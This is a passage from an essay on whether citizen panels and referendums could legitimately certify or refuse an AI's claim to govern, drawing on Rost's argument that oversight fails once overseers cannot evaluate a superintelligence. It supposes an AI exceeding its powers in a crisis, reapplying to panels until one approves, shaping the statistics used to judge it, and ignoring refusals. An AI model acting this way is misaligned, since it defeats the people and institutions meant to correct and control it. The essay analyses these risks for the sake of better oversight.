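The panel issues 4.25 right certificates for every wrong one, so letting it certify is worthwhile only if giving power to an AI that informed people would reject is less than 4.25 times as bad as turning away one they would accept. That could well be true for an AI that sets bus timetables, but it almost certainly isn't for one that commands the army, because a wrong refusal can be corrected the following year and a wrong certificate may never be.

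Suppose that the panel may only refuse, and that anything it lets through goes to a referendum. If voters approve 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, the two checks together let through 76.5% of true claims and 6% of false ones. A true claim is then almost 13 times as likely to pass as a false one, compared with 4.25 times under the panel alone. More true claims also fail, 23.5% instead of 15%.

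There is also less to gain from abusing a power to refuse. An AI that fooled a panel with only this power would still have to ask the voters, whereas fooling a panel that could certify consent would put it in office at once. People outside the panel would also still have their own say, which partly answers Lafont's objection to deferring to strangers.

Refusal can also do harm, because it favours the present state of affairs, which might be terrible. If an honest AI could prevent a famine, a year's delay would be a serious harm, and the 4.25 would have to be compared with the number of lives lost. Governments and companies that stood to lose power could also try to get a panel to refuse.

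The AI could also keep asking new panels until one approves. If each panel has a 20% chance of approving a false claim, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will approve it. The rules would have to limit repeat attempts, or require two approvals in a row after a refusal.

A panel's refusal must also be binding. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a weak form of refusal in the European Union. If enough national parliaments object that a draft law deals with something better left to member states, the European Commission must review the draft but may then keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support among governments, but did not accept the parliaments' argument. An AI that only had to review its plans after a panel refused could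 likewise withdraw them without accepting the panel's argument, or could keep them.

Even a sound certificate can go out of date. Rost describes three ways a limited AI authority could grow. Legislatures might hand the AI one task after another because it had done the last one well. The AI might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. Or the boundaries between its tasks and everyone else's might be too vague to enforce. Each step could be lawful and even popular, but after ten of them the AI would have powers that no panel had considered. A certificate should therefore name the powers it covers and expire when they change.

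### When separate checks fail together

The referendum made the panel's approval safer only because voters and panel made different mistakes. If every false claim that fooled the panel also fooled the voters, the two checks together would still let through 20% of false claims, and the ratio would be 3.8, slightly worse than with the panel alone. Rost argues that we should expect roughly this overlap in mistakes with a superintelligence.

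He starts with how people control powerful experts now. A central bank knows far more about monetary policy than most members of parliament, but it publishes its minutes, its governor has to answer questions, and politicians can replace the governor. When one of these checks fails, another can make up for it. If the minutes are obscure, a committee can demand an explanation, and if the explanation is poor, the committee can recommend a new governor.

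According to Rost, this works because the overseers, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. He calls the underlying condition cognitive comparability, meaning that governors and governed have minds of roughly the same kind and power. If that condition failed, people could still read the AI's reasoning, question the AI and threaten to replace it, but they could not follow its reasoning, judge its answers or know whether it deserved to be replaced. All three checks depend on the overseer's ability to evaluate the AI independently, so they weaken together.

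Rost imagines a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job, with limited powers, regular reauthorisation and a legal override. He applies six tests to it, and it fails four for reasons that would persist however engineers built it. He thinks better institutions might solve two of the four, the growth of its powers and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to the other two, which are how an authority can justify itself to people who can't understand its reasons and how people can be free of domination by something so much more capable than they are.

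Separate agenda and review panels, specialists, published reasons and a later referendum all share one weak point if everyone involved relies on the AI to explain what its rule would mean, even though these safeguards look independent.

Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory and so were bound to condemn rule by a superior mind. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the tests can be passed, but it doesn't show that anything much cleverer than its overseers could pass them, which was the critic's point. His better answer is to admit the assumption and ask what follows from it.

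One of the stronger replies is to use several AIs to check one another. Rost accepts that this could help, and studies a single AI mainly because it is the simplest case. Rival AIs could restore some of the missing ability to evaluate, under the conditions economists have worked out for competing suppliers of evidence. But the public would still have to know that the rivals' interests really differed, and the rivals might be their only source of information about that.

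Another reply is that people can judge an authority by its results. Patients who know no pharmacology can tell whether they recovered. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, but it requires people to be able to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence running an economy would change so much that there might be no fair comparison, and it could shape the statistics people used to judge it. He suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. A panel would be well placed to list those areas.

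The AI's reasoning might also be less mysterious than Rost expects. He distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see everything and still not follow it. Better tools could fix opacity, but he expects incomprehensibility, since an AI limited to thoughts that humans can follow would lose much of its advantage. Still, an AI might reach its conclusions by incomprehensible means and support some of them with evidence that people could check, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with a crossword.

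Perhaps the best reply is that some parts of an audit don't depend on understanding the AI. People can draw names from a drum and count paper ballots in public. They can know that they don't want to be ruled even if they can't fault the argument for it, and a panel can refuse a claim because nobody has proved it. These protections would still work if the AI were far more intelligent than the panel, while cross-examining witnesses might not. They are a reason to give panels the power to refuse but to be wary of letting them certify, since certifying takes the kind of judgement that Rost expects to fail.

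However, a refusal works only if the AI obeys it. Rost cites the Roman general Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Like other Roman dictators, he was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who could have punished him for staying. A superintelligence might accept a panel's refusal because its makers had succeeded in making it respect human decisions, or because it had concluded for itself that people's trust was worth keeping, but no panel could establish beforehand that it would.
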